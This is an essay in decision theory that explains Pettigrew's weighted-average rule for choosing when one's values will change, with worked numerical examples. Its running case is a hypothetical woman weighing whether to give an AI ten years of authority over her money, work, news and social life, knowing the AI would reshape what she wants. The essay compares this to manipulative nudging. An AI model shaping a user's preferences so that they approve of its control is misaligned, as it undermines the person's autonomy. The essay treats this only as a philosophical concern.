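# Weighting present and future selves when AI shapes what the future selves prefer

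## Why changing values are a problem for choice

Decision theory studies how a person should choose given what they believe and what they value. This is difficult when the person's values may change during the part of their life that the choice affects, because their present and later values may favour different options. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) proposes that the person choose by a weighted average of how strongly their past, present and future selves value each outcome, where a self is the person during a stretch of time in which their values stay the same. The present self makes the decision, which may affect what later selves value. The problem becomes harder when one of the options is to hand decisions to an AI system that will itself influence what the later selves want.

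### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice in economics and much of philosophy. It uses credences and utilities. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for no confidence to 1 for certainty. A utility is a number representing how strongly a self values an outcome, all things considered. To evaluate an option, the chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by their credence that it will come about if they take the option, then adds up the products. The rational choice is the option with the highest total.

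Pettigrew illustrates this with a learner driver who has a test in four weeks and must decide whether to practise. With some invented numbers, the learner values passing without the bother of practice at 10, passing after practice at 8, failing without practice at 2 and failing after practice at 1. Their credence in passing is 0.8 if they practise and 0.4 if they do not. Practising has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6, and not practising has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, so the learner should practise. For a more gifted learner, whose credence in passing without practice is 0.7, not practising has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so they can skip practice.

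The sum uses a single set of utilities. This works here because the learner will want the licence in four weeks about as much as they want it now. But some options change the utilities. The sum could then use the utilities of the present self or of any later self that the options might bring about, and the formula doesn't specify which. Pettigrew (2021) writes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that standard decision theory can seem to give no guidance on this question.

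His main example is whether to adopt a child, a decision he struggled with for over a decade. In the 2021 version, the chooser has a close group of friends and spends much of their free time helping to run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults. They prefer that life to being a parent, but they know that if they adopted, they would come to love the child so much that they would rather spend their time with the child than with their friends or at the club. Staying child-free is therefore better according to their present utilities, but adopting is better according to the utilities they would have as a parent.

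The chooser also cannot settle the matter by deferring to the later self, because the choice determines which later self will exist. If the chooser adopted, they would be glad they had. If they stayed child-free, their values would not change and they would be glad of that choice. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Cheragh would regret either choice. She has an idea for a novel that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise her standards above what the novel achieves. If she writes it, she will wish she had not, and if she does not write it, she will wish she had.

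### Big decisions and transformative experience

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices like these "big" decisions well before Pettigrew wrote about them. She compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. In a small decision, such as taking one of several identical candies from a bowl, the person has no preference to go on and simply picks. *Opting*, her essay of 1984/85, gave big decisions four marks. A big decision transforms the person's beliefs and utilities. It is irreversible or extremely hard to reverse. The person knows both of these things while deciding. And the rejected option stays on their mind afterwards, sometimes as the standard by which they judge how their life has gone. Edward VIII's abdication is one of her examples. She developed the idea further in *Big Decisions* (2006). *Transformative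 choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, explains that she thought the usual weighing fails here because it has to draw on the person's present beliefs and desires, which she called the "rationality base", and the decision will alter them. She therefore wrote that people "opt" in such cases. In her view they cannot opt rationally, though she hoped that they could still opt reasonably.

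The philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two effects of such an experience. It transforms a person epistemically when it teaches them what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. A first taste of Vegemite probably does only that. It transforms them personally when it changes their core preferences and life goals. Parenthood, Paul's central case, does both. Most of the debate that Villiger's *Transformative Experience* (2024) surveys is about the epistemic effect. Someone who cannot imagine being a parent cannot assign a utility to it, so they cannot complete the calculation. The personal effect is a problem even for someone who can assign every utility, because they must still decide whether to count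 their past, present or transformed preferences. Pettigrew's rule addresses this second problem. His short post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), on the Cardiff University blog Open for Debate, adds emigration as a second everyday case. It cites work by the social psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that migrants' values shift towards those of the society they join.

Some philosophers deny that changing values leave a gap in standard decision theory. Villiger reports a reply from Isaacs and Khan that, under standard theory, people use only their current preferences, so a transformative choice is just a very uncertain one. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, also holds that a choice poses no difficulty for standard approaches when a later event, such as the experience of parenthood, changes the chooser. She thinks the real challenge comes from choices in which people change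 themselves by making a commitment, as when a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her wealth to volunteer in a war zone. Sarah Moss suggested to Pettigrew that a person's present utilities already include how much they now care about what their other selves want.

The strength of these replies depends on what a utility is. For a constructivist, preferences between options are basic and utilities only summarise them. Pettigrew concedes that Moss's point is correct on this account, because the utility already reflects anything that affects the preference. But Pettigrew is a realist, who takes utilities and credences to be actual states of mind from which people form their preferences. On his view, there is a fact about how strongly the chooser now values evenings at the club, and a separate question about which utility they should use to decide, knowing that this value will fade. He calls the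 first utility local and the second global, or decision-making.

Appealing to present preferences is a problem even for someone who doesn't share his realism. If the present self's values decide alone, a gain to a later self, however large, counts only if the present self cares about it, and people can rationally choose to outgrow their current outlook only if that outlook already recommends it. Pettigrew calls this a tyranny of the current self. So the theory yields a verdict if we add that present utilities are the ones to use, but that addition needs its own argument.

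### Three answers that Pettigrew rejects

One way to avoid the problem is to hold that values never really change. Someone who enjoys lemon sorbet more than dark chocolate ice cream on Monday, and the reverse on Friday, values the pleasure of eating all week and should order chocolate for Friday. Pettigrew accepts this for ice cream, but his case of Aneri is harder. She is choosing between a conservation job and police training, and she values conformity a little more than self-direction. Police work would make her value conformity much more, and would then suit her very slightly better than the conservation job suits her now. The best candidate for what she values throughout is getting whatever she prefers at the time, which suggests scoring each moment of a life by the values of the self alive at that moment and adding the scores. But this method would require Aneri to join the police,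 and would require anyone to accept any change of values, however drastic, so long as the new values were better satisfied. A person willing to live like that would hardly count as valuing anything. The method also gives the wrong result for Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel for as long as she is writing it and will stop caring once it is finished. She never gets what she wants at the time she wants it, so the method counts against starting, although starting would not be irrational.

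Another proposal is to choose according to higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. Someone who enjoys reality television may wish that they enjoyed Handel. Similarly, someone may prefer to be child-free but wish they were the sort of person who wanted a child, and on this proposal they should adopt. Pettigrew attributes something close to this view to Ullmann-Margalit. A note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who was reluctant to become a father. Parenthood had made his friends boring, and he didn't want to end up like them. He had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. He also seems to have approved of his new preferences, so his second-order preferences had changed along with his first-order ones. The story illustrates Pettigrew's first objection, which is that when higher-order preferences change too, the chooser has to ask which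 of them to consult, and moving up to third-order preferences only raises the question again. His second objection concerns cases in which the higher-order preferences stay the same. A clash between the two levels is an incoherence, and people can resolve it by changing either level. They can learn to like Handel or stop minding that they don't. Pettigrew finds no principled reason why the higher level should take priority.

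The most ambitious answer treats values as a kind of belief about the one true utility function, which assigns an objectively correct number to every outcome. A person's utilities at any time are their best estimate of it. Franklin now ranks health charities above educational ones and expects to reverse the order by retirement. On this view, he should treat his older self's ranking as evidence, revise his own estimate as far as that evidence warrants, and act on the result. Pettigrew grants that this could handle every case, but argues that people can treat credences this way and not values, unless values really are beliefs. Someone who decides for a group using their own best estimate of the facts wrongs nobody, because all the members wanted the truth, whereas someone who takes note of everybody's values and then decides by their own values treats the others unfairly. He objects to the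 one true utility function because it requires far too many objective facts. Most people accept that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but the view also needs a fact about whether a life in particle physics is better than a life in a band, and by exactly how much. This objection appeals to plausibility, and a committed objectivist could accept the extra facts. For anyone who finds them incredible, the selves' disagreement is genuine, and a decision has to take account of it, as Pettigrew's weighted average is meant to do.

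### Nadia's delegation

Nadia, a hypothetical person, is considering giving an AI standing authority to make decisions about her money, her work, the news she reads and her social calendar for ten years. Right now, she would much rather run her own life. If she delegates, the AI's decisions will change her over those ten years, and her later self will be delighted with the arrangement. If she does not, her values will stay as they are.

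| Whose utilities | Delegated life | Self-run life |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's present self | 2 | 6 |
| Her later self, if she delegates | 18 | 1 |
| Her later self, if she does not delegate | 2 | 6 |

Suppose Nadia is certain of all these numbers and they sit on one common scale, which is a large assumption. Her credences then no longer affect the result, which depends only on whose utilities she uses. By her present self's utilities, not delegating is better, by 6 to 2. If each life is scored by the later self who lives it, delegating is better, by 18 to 6. Her later self is also content with whichever choice she made, preferring the delegated life by 18 to 1 if she delegated and the self-run life by 6 to 2 if she did not.

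Nadia's case is so far the adoption case with numbers added, except that the new values have a different source. A child changes its parents without intending to, whereas the AI would choose what Nadia reads, whom she meets and what she works on, all of which help shape what a person wants. The case assumes that she changes; how much existing systems change people is an empirical question. The rise from 2 to 18 also need not mean that the delegated life has improved, since it could be the same life, day for day, with only Nadia's opinion of it changed.

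Pettigrew describes a similar case, in which a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant person into adopting a child. When the parent later learns of the campaign, they are glad of it, because raising the child has become the most important thing in their life. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed testing such "nudges" by whether the person influenced is happy about it afterwards. The campaign passes that test, yet it seems incompatible with the person's autonomy. Nadia's later self would judge the AI in the same way as the parent judges the campaign. How much, then, should the self who says 18 count, and does it matter that the AI made her say it?

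## Pettigrew's weighted average of one person's selves

Pettigrew thinks of a person as a kind of organisation. The University of Bristol existed in 1925, 1976 and 2018, with different members each time, and whoever runs it acts for all of them. A person likewise lasts a whole life while one self succeeds another. The present self is the chief executive, and decides on behalf of the past and future selves until the next one takes over. On this view, Nadia's choice about the AI is a group decision, and she has to combine her selves' attitudes into one set that she can act on.

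Pettigrew calls his way of combining the selves' values the Aggregate Utility Solution, or the aggregate utility rule for short. For each way things might go, the person takes a weighted average of how strongly their selves value it. They then use these averages and their present credences to work out each option's expected utility, and choose the option with the highest.

### The formula

In symbols, the value V of an option a is:

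V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × [ Σᵢ w(s, i) × u(s, i) ]

The sign Σ means "add up". A state, s, describes how the world turns out and what the person's utilities are at each time. P(s | a) is the present self's credence that s will occur if they take option a. The selves in state s are numbered by i, from the earliest to the last. The utility u(s, i) is how strongly self i values the world that s describes, and w(s, i) is that self's weight, a number from 0 to 1. The weights in each state sum to 1. The square bracket gives one number for each state, and the rest is the same expected utility sum that the learner driver used.

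Every state has its own list of selves, because what a person does can affect who they become. If Nadia delegates, her list contains her present self and a later self who is delighted with the arrangement. If she doesn't, the later self has the same values as her present self. The group of selves depends on her choice, so she cannot take one vote among all of them and has to average within each state.

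The weights can also differ between states. Pettigrew wants to allow this because he thinks a self's weight should depend partly on how closely it resembles the present self, and a later self may resemble the present self closely in one state and hardly at all in another. But weights that differ between states can make the formula favour an option that every self likes less. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats, and their values will change in the same way whichever they take. Their present self values the first flat at 2 and the second at 3, and their later self values them at 10 and 11. If the later self has all the weight in the state with the first flat and none in the state with the second, the first flat scores 10 and the second scores 3, although both selves prefer the second. Those weights would be perverse, but the formula does not exclude them. With the same weights in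 both states, the second flat would always win.

### Aneri's threshold, and Nadia's

Pettigrew's main worked example is Aneri, who is choosing between conservation work and the police. Her past and present selves both give conservation work a utility of 6 and police work a utility of 2. If she goes into conservation, her values stay the same and her later self also gives that life a utility of 6. If she joins the police, her later self gives that life a utility of 18.

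Conservation work scores 6 however Aneri sets the weights, because every self in the state where she chooses it values it at 6. Let w be the weight of her later self in the state where she joins the police. Her past and present selves share the remaining 1 − w, so police work scores 2 × (1 − w) + 18 × w, or 2 + 16w. This beats conservation work only if w is greater than (6 − 2) / (18 − 2), or 1/4. The numerator is how much more her present self values conservation work than police work, and the denominator is how much more her later self values police work than her present self does.

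The threshold depends heavily on the utility of 18 that Aneri's later self gives police work. When Pettigrew introduces Aneri, he says that police work would suit her later self only very slightly better than conservation suits her now, but 18 is three times 6. If the later self gave police work 6.5, her weight would have to exceed 8/9. If she gave it 42, any weight above 1/10 would be enough. (Elsewhere in the book he gives Aneri utilities of 3, 5 and 10, for a threshold of 2/7.) A later self with a strong enough preference can therefore decide the outcome even with a small weight, unless her weight falls as her utility rises. Pettigrew adds that people usually choose careers when they are young, so a realistic version of the case would have many later selves. If they all gave police work 18, their combined weight would have to exceed 1/4.

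Nadia's case has the same structure and the same numbers, 2, 6 and 18. Not delegating scores 6 whatever the weights. Delegating scores 2 + 16w, where w is her later self's weight in the state where she delegates, so she should delegate only if w is above 1/4.

| Later self's weight if Nadia delegates | Score for delegating | Score for not delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6 |
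| 0.25 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 18 | 6 |

If the weight is 0, the result matches her present self's verdict, and if it is 1, the delegated life's score comes entirely from the self who ends up living it. At equal weights she should delegate, because delegating scores 10 and not delegating scores 6.

If Nadia delegates, her later self will give the self-run life only 1, and if she doesn't, her later self will give the delegated life only 2. Pettigrew's rule ignores both numbers because it counts only how each self values the world in its own state. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006), to which Pettigrew's title alludes, reaches a similar conclusion from the case of someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. Bykvist holds that how a person would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what they prudentially ought to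 do. So the dislike Nadia would feel for the self-run life after delegating adds nothing to the case for delegating.

All this assumes that Nadia is certain how the AI would change her. Suppose she has credence p that it will change her as described. Otherwise, her values will stay the same, and her later self will give the delegated life 2, as she does now. Delegating then scores p × (2 + 16w) + (1 − p) × 2, which comes to 2 + 16pw. She should delegate only if pw is greater than 1/4. If p is 1/2, her later self needs a weight above 1/2. If p is 1/4 or less, no weight is high enough to justify delegating.

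### What to combine

Pettigrew's rule averages the selves' utilities. Combining their rankings of the options, as in an election, would be simpler, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings can satisfy three attractive conditions at once: the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do, no single member always decides, and the group's ordering of two options depends only on how the members order those two. Pettigrew is willing to give up the last condition. If someone ranks several other options between two jobs, that is some evidence that they care a lot about the difference between the jobs, and a good method might use that evidence.

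His main complaint is that rankings leave out how much anyone cares. He imagines two groups of three people. Members of the first assign utilities of 10, 4 and 7 to option A and 1, 5 and 3 to option B. Members of the second assign 5, 1 and 6 to A and 4, 10 and 4 to B. In both groups, the first and third members prefer A and the second prefers B, so the rankings are the same. But A has the higher average in the first group, by 7 to 3, and B has the higher average in the second, by 6 to 4. Similarly, Aneri's present self ranks conservation first and her later self as a police officer ranks the police first. From those rankings alone, she could not tell whether her later self's utility was 6.5 or 18.

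A more serious alternative is to have each self calculate expected utilities from its own credences, and then average the results. If every self gave one option a higher expected utility than another, the average would too (at least with the same selves and weights throughout). Pettigrew's method doesn't guarantee this, but he thinks the guarantee matters less than it seems, because people can agree on a verdict for opposite reasons. Suppose ten miners are trapped in one of two flooding shafts and rescuers can block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. Kai is certain the miners are in shaft A, and Leo is certain they are in shaft B. Both believe they should block a shaft. But if the two count equally, blocking either shaft saves five miners in expectation and blocking neither saves nine, so as a pair they should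 block neither.

Averaging Kai's and Leo's expected utilities gives the same answer, so the case doesn't itself count against that method. The case supports the more general principle that when people's reasons are available, we should combine those reasons first and then work out the verdict. For Pettigrew, the reasons are credences and utilities. He accepts that this won't persuade a constructivist, who thinks credences and utilities cannot be the reasons for preferences.

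Pettigrew averages the selves' utilities but uses the present self's credences as they stand. If Nadia learns that in ten years she will be more confident that the AI manages money well, this may be evidence about the AI, and she should take it into account now like any other evidence. If she has done that properly, her present credences already reflect whatever she can learn from her other selves' opinions, and averaging would count those opinions twice. Utilities are different for anyone who denies that there is one true utility function. Learning that her later self will love the delegated life doesn't correct Nadia's own view of it, so the rule still has to include that self's utilities in the average. Because the rule uses only her present credences, any false beliefs her later self gets from the AI's choice of news would not directly affect her decision today.

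### Why an arithmetic average

Numbers can also be combined by taking the median, or by multiplying them together and taking a root. Pettigrew's argument for the weighted arithmetic average starts from a principle he calls minimal mutilation: a compromise between several people should be no further from their attitudes than it needs to be. Suppose Omar gives the cinema a utility of 3 and darts 6, Pepijn gives them 8 and 9, and Quentin gives them 6 and 3. Setting the group's utilities at 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be a bad compromise, because 6 and 4 would be closer to all three of them.

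To make this exact, he needs a measure of distance between sets of utilities, and he sets out five conditions for it. One is that an outcome on which two people agree exactly adds nothing to the distance between them. Another is that swapping two of one person's utilities increases the distance if the two people then stop ranking those outcomes in the same order. The only measures that meet all five conditions are ordinary straight-line distance and those that always rank distances in the same order as it does. Bruno de Finetti proved the remaining step, that a compromise is a weighted arithmetic average of the people's utilities if and only if no alternative is closer to every one of them.

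In the state where Nadia delegates, her present self gives the delegated life 2 and the self-run life 6, while her later self gives them 18 and 1. A compromise that gives each life 10 is a distance of about 8.9 from the present self's values and 12.0 from the later self's. The equal-weight average, which gives them 10 and 3.5, is about 8.4 from both.

The argument does not determine the weights, so it rules out other kinds of average without ruling out the verdicts they would give. It requires one set of weights to produce the compromise across all the outcomes that the selves value. But the rule uses only one outcome from each state, the one that happens in it, and it lets the weights change from state to state. For a single outcome, any number between the lowest and highest utilities is a weighted average of those two at some weights. Suppose Nadia used the geometric mean, which for two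 numbers is the square root of their product. The delegated life would score √(2 × 18) = 6, and she would be indifferent. The arithmetic average also gives 6 if the later self's weight is 1/4.

Another, simpler reason to prefer the arithmetic average is that the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, like that of a temperature scale, so adding the same amount to every utility should make no difference. If we add 10 to all of Nadia's numbers, the arithmetic threshold is still 1/4. But the geometric mean for the delegated life becomes the square root of 12 × 28, or about 18.3, while the self-run life scores 16. Nadia would go from indifference to preferring delegation only because we moved the zero point.

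The distance argument applies to any attitudes that we can represent with numbers, including credences, so Pettigrew also has to deal with the known oddities of averaging credences. Suppose Adila thinks it 80% likely to rain in Bristol tomorrow and 20% likely that the Pope is left-handed, while Benicio's figures are 40% and 10%. Both are sure that the two matters are independent. If we average their credences and then learn that the Pope is left-handed, the average credence in rain rises from 60% to about 67%. Pettigrew defends this result on the grounds that Adila was more confident of something that proved true, so her opinions deserve more weight from then on. Raising her weight from 1/2 to 2/3 gives the new figure. This defence relies on there being a fact about who was right. For a subjectivist like Pettigrew, no such fact could show that Nadia's later self was a better judge of the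 delegated life than her present self.

### How finely to describe the states

The philosopher Matthias Hild found a more troublesome feature of this kind of averaging. Its verdict can change with how much detail we use to describe the states. Pettigrew illustrates this with Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both value staying at home at 0. The film is either about the president or about politics in the city. Maura would give the first 3 and the second −5, and Noni would give them −5 and 3. Each is 75% confident that the film is the one they would like, so each gives "seeing *Washington*" an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1. If we average at this level, they should go. But if we describe the two possible films separately and give the two people equal weight, each film has an average utility of −1, so they should stay at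 home whichever film it is.

The same can happen to the selves of one person. In another of Pettigrew's examples, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. He values not adopting at 1 and being Sophie's parent at 2, whether she is an introvert or an extrovert. As he learns more about her, his later selves come to place a high value on the temperament they think she probably has and to dread the other. After five years, for instance, he might be 75% confident that she is an extrovert, and value being her parent at 6 if she is an extrovert and −10 if she is an introvert. Being her parent still has an expected utility of 2, as it does at every stage, so adopting wins by 2 to 1. But if the states specify her temperament and his three selves have equal weight, adopting scores 0 and loses.

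The two descriptions disagree because a utility for something as broad as "being Sophie's parent" already depends on beliefs. The later self's utility of 2 depends on how confident that self is about what Sophie is like. When Pettigrew averages at the broad level, he includes the later self's credences, whereas at the finer level he uses only his present ones.

He replies that the right level of description is the one at which adding detail to the states would not change any self's utilities. If someone cared only about pleasure and pain, a state would have to specify all the pleasure and pain, but it could leave out whether Mozart was taller than five foot four. For a person whose values change, the states have to specify everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Describing the states in finer detail than that does not change the verdict.

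This makes the rule consistent but hard to use. Pettigrew shows that the level of detail makes no difference when someone is certain how their utilities will develop and that they will learn nothing new. Nadia's case is simple enough to meet that condition, but someone really considering such an arrangement would not meet it. "The delegated life" covers lives with quite different friends, jobs and opinions, and the AI's decisions would affect which of these differences they came to care about. They would need to know what all their possible later selves cared about before they could write down the states.

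### Objections to the rule as a guide

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the rule gives little help to someone who has to decide. Pettigrew's Fernando can commit now to giving 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to, but he knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Whether he should commit depends on the weights, and rationality requires only that they sum to 1. Burri grants that the rule can serve as a check, since a decision that no weights could justify is worth reconsidering. But this check doesn't help in Nadia's case, because some weights favour delegating and others favour not delegating.

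Pettigrew answers that some weights are more reasonable than others even when rationality doesn't require them. Fernando can reasonably give his present self more weight because the retired self will share fewer of his memories and values. Burri replies with Fernanda, who now wants the portraits but knows that on retiring she will want to give to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, but Burri thinks it at least as reasonable for her to give more weight to the later self, whose values are morally better. Pettigrew could accept this, because he doesn't claim to have listed everything that bears on the weights. But the more considerations he admits, the less anyone can work out what to do from the rule alone. Burri concludes that this is a limit on decision theory in general and recommends the book anyway. I would rate the rule's benefit a little higher than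 Burri does, because Nadia at least learns that her decision depends on whether one weight exceeds 1/4.

Strohmaier (2021), reviewing Pettigrew's book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, finds its three-page treatment of higher-order utilities too short, especially as they return in a later chapter. The complaint matters because some people already have a view about which self they should become. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Giang values seriousness in everything, wishes he valued it slightly less, and knows that spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect. Pettigrew could reply that this wish already counts in the average, against someone who thinks it settles the matter alone. If Giang now values a future in which he has loosened up, his present utility for that future is higher, and he may also have a reason to give that later self more weight. On this view, the utilities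 of his selves who don't share the wish still count.

Pettigrew names some simplifications that a complete theory would have to remove. One is that every state contains the same number of selves. If the AI changed Nadia's values three times in ten years, there would be three later selves in the state where she delegates. With equal weights, they would together have 3/4 of the total weight, while a single later self would have 1/2. The number of times she changed would then affect the result even if every later self gave the delegated life the same utility of 18. Another simplification is that each self has one exact utility for each outcome. Pettigrew suggests representing a less definite self by a set of utility functions, but leaves open how to combine such sets. If Nadia could say only that her later self's utility would be between 10 and 30, the threshold could be anywhere from 1/2 down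 to 1/7, and at a weight of 0.3 the rule would give no clear answer.

Another objection is to the standard method, based on gambles, that Pettigrew uses to measure utilities. On a scale where the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best 10, an outcome has a utility of 7.5 if someone would be equally happy with it for certain or with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that this method fails when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. Without the danger, mountaineers would have a different experience and wouldn't feel the same sense of achievement. Randell thinks many transformative experiences are like this, because part of their value lies in facing the chance of becoming someone one would now dislike. If so, a person's willingness to gamble for such an experience is a poor measure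 of how much they value it.

Pettigrew concedes that the method can give wrong results, as a thermometer can. For him a utility is the strength of a desire, which also shows in how much a person hopes for something and how disappointed they are to miss it, so a wrong result doesn't mean there was nothing to measure. Randell agrees that the method usually works, but holds that it breaks down for transformative choices, which are the choices Pettigrew designed the rule for. Pettigrew's reply defends the claim that Nadia's utilities exist, but it doesn't give her a reliable way to find them. She may value running her own life partly because the mistakes would be hers to make, and offering her a lottery between the two lives would not measure that.

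## Measuring the wants of different selves on one scale

Nadia's threshold of 1/4 comes from comparing her present self's 2 and 6 with her later self's 18. This makes sense only if both selves' numbers are on the same scale, which was simply assumed in the example. Economists have long debated how to compare the strength of different people's wants. The philosopher R. A. Briggs raised the same problem for one person's different selves in a 2015 paper, *Transformative Experience and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

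### Zero and unit

The gamble method of measuring utilities can assign any number to the worst outcome and any higher number to the best. An outcome with a utility of 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 has a utility of 50 on a scale from −100 to 100, and both scales describe the person equally well. In general, if a utility function u represents someone's values, so does αu + β, where α is any positive number and β is any number. Changing α changes the unit of the scale, and changing β moves its zero.

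The freedom to choose a scale does no harm for a single self, because the same option comes out best on every version of the scale. But Pettigrew compares averaging two selves' utilities without a common scale to working out the Earth's average temperature from Celsius readings in the north and Fahrenheit readings in the south. Suppose a person's present self prefers the town to the country by 4, and their later self prefers the country to the town by 3. With equal weights, the person should live in town. If we double all the later self's numbers, that self prefers the country by 6 and the person should live in the country, although neither self's wants have changed. "Equal weight" therefore has no definite meaning until the two selves share a scale.

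Unlike constructivists, realists such as Pettigrew think there is a fact about which scale is right. But they still need a way to find out how one self's desires compare with another's.

### Why the zero matters

A shared unit is enough to rank the options if the same selves will exist whatever the person chooses and each self's weight is the same in every state. Adding a constant β to all of one self's utilities then raises every option's score by that self's weight times β, so the options stay in the same order.

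Pettigrew shows that sharing a unit with the present self isn't enough when the choice determines which later self will exist. The later selves in states s and s′ have different utility functions, and the shared unit doesn't settle where either function's zero should be. We can therefore add β to the utilities of the self in s and a different amount, β′, to those of the self in s′. Let w be the later self's weight in each state. The score for the option that leads to s then changes by w(s) × β, and the score for the option that leads to s′ changes by w(s′) × β′. If both weights are above zero, we can choose β and β′ so that either option wins. The same problem arises in choices made for a group if the options affect who will be in it or what its members will value.

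The scale used for each later self can change which of Nadia's options scores higher. Shaping is any change in a later self's values that the AI causes, intended or not. If Nadia delegates, she will have a shaped later self, who gives the delegated life 18 and the self-run life 1. If she doesn't, she will have an unshaped later self, who gives the delegated life 2 and the self-run life 6. Suppose we add 20 to both of the unshaped self's numbers, making them 22 and 26. That self still prefers the self-run life by 4. But if w is the later self's weight in either case, not delegating now scores 6 × (1 − w) + 26 × w, or 6 + 20w, instead of 6. Delegating still scores 2 + 16w, which is now lower at every weight, although it was higher at every weight above 1/4 before we added 20.

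| Change to the scale | Score for delegating | Score for not delegating | Delegating wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 16w | 6 | w is above 1/4 |
| Add 20 to the unshaped self's numbers | 2 + 16w | 6 + 20w | never |
| Add 20 to the shaped self's numbers | 2 + 36w | 6 | w is above 1/9 |
| Subtract 12 from the shaped self's numbers | 2 + 4w | 6 | never |
| Halve the shaped self's numbers | 2 + 7w | 6 | w is above 4/7 |

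Two selves can agree about every option and every gamble while one of them cares more about everything. Nadia's preferences alone therefore can't show that her values stay equally strong if she doesn't delegate. We already assume this when we say in the example that her values stay the same, which is why adding 20 to the unshaped self's numbers may look like cheating. For the shaped self, there isn't even an obvious starting point.

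### Proposals that fail

The best-known proposal, from the economist John Harsanyi, relies on what he called empathetic preferences. If Aneri knows her friends Ben and Camille well, she can ask whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another. She can also consider gambles between such combinations. If she ranks Ben's outcomes as Ben does and Camille's as Camille does, the gamble method gives both friends utilities on a single scale.

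To use this method on her own selves, Nadia would have to imagine wanting what her shaped self wants. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this in the cases that matter most. He asks whether he could judge if losing his job as he is now would be worse than his child losing their job after he has become a parent. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that he couldn't. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue more generally against basing comparisons between people on preferences of this kind. Even with perfect empathy, Nadia's two selves might disagree. Her present self could understand exactly how delighted her shaped self would be and still hate the thought of being her, while the shaped self would rank the same combinations in the opposite order.

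The zero-one rule avoids the need for empathy by giving everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and everyone's best a utility of 1, which is enough to fix the whole scale. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining ever worse outcomes. Suppose lemon ice cream starts at 0.5 on Michael's scale, and he then imagines an outcome as far below his old worst as his old best is above it. The new outcome becomes 0, and the ice cream rises to 0.75, even though his desire for it has not grown stronger.

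Pettigrew notes that people who suffer a calamity often report low well-being at first and later report about the same level as before. This may be because they have stretched their scale to include the awful things they now know about. Their reports could then recover even if they still valued their new situation less. This is relevant to an objection from Paul, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that people can make meaningful comparisons between their own selves. The encyclopedia mentions research on how disabled people judge their own welfare as evidence that such comparisons are difficult.

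The zero-one rule would also settle Nadia's case for a bad reason. If her two lives were the only outcomes, each self would score its preferred life 1 and the other 0. Delegating would score w and not delegating would score 1, so delegating could never win, however much happier the shaped self was. If we included other outcomes, the result would depend on the best and worst things each self could think of. An AI that chose Nadia's news could change those extremes without changing what she thought of either life.

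Another way to find fixed points is to look for outcomes that both selves value equally. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested something similar for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Two theories of rights may differ on how bad torture is compared with killing, but not on outcomes in which nobody's rights are violated. We can use two of those outcomes to put the theories on one scale. Similarly, we could use coffee and tea to compare Nadia's present and future selves if she likes each as much after ten years of delegation as she does today.

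This fails because a utility belongs to a whole outcome. Any whole outcome that includes coffee also includes who runs Nadia's life, and her selves disagree about that. Leaving it unspecified doesn't help, because each self then averages over the possibilities using its own credences. Suppose coffee adds 1 to either life, and Nadia now thinks it equally likely that she will delegate or not. Her present utility for "having coffee" is 1 plus the average of 2 and 6, which is 5. Her shaped self knows that she is living the delegated life, so that self's utility is 1 + 18 = 19, even though her taste for coffee hasn't changed.

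The difference that coffee makes has stayed the same. If tea adds nothing, both selves value a life with coffee 1 unit more than the same life with tea. Pettigrew calls using such a difference the fixed interval solution. It gives the selves a common unit but does not fix the zero point. The shaped self's values could still be 18 and 1, or 6 and −11, and only the first pair ever favours delegating.

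### Matching intervals

Pettigrew's own solution, which he calls matching intervals, compares a change in how much someone values one outcome with the difference between how much they valued two outcomes at a single time. For example, Aneri might judge that joining the police has raised the value she gives to being a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream, and that the rise equals the difference in value she used to see between that life and the same life with vanilla. This judgement shows how far one of her utilities has moved on her old scale. Together with a second such judgement about another outcome, it fixes both the zero and the unit.

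Suppose Nadia's present self assigns a utility of 6 to the self-run life and −10 to the same life without her closest friends, a difference of 16. After ten years of delegation, she judges that her liking for the delegated life has risen by as much as her friends used to be worth to her. Her utility for it has then risen from 2 to 18. If she also judges that her liking for the self-run life has fallen by 5, measured against another of her old differences, its new utility is 1. From these two numbers and her new preferences, we can work out the rest of her new utilities on the old scale.

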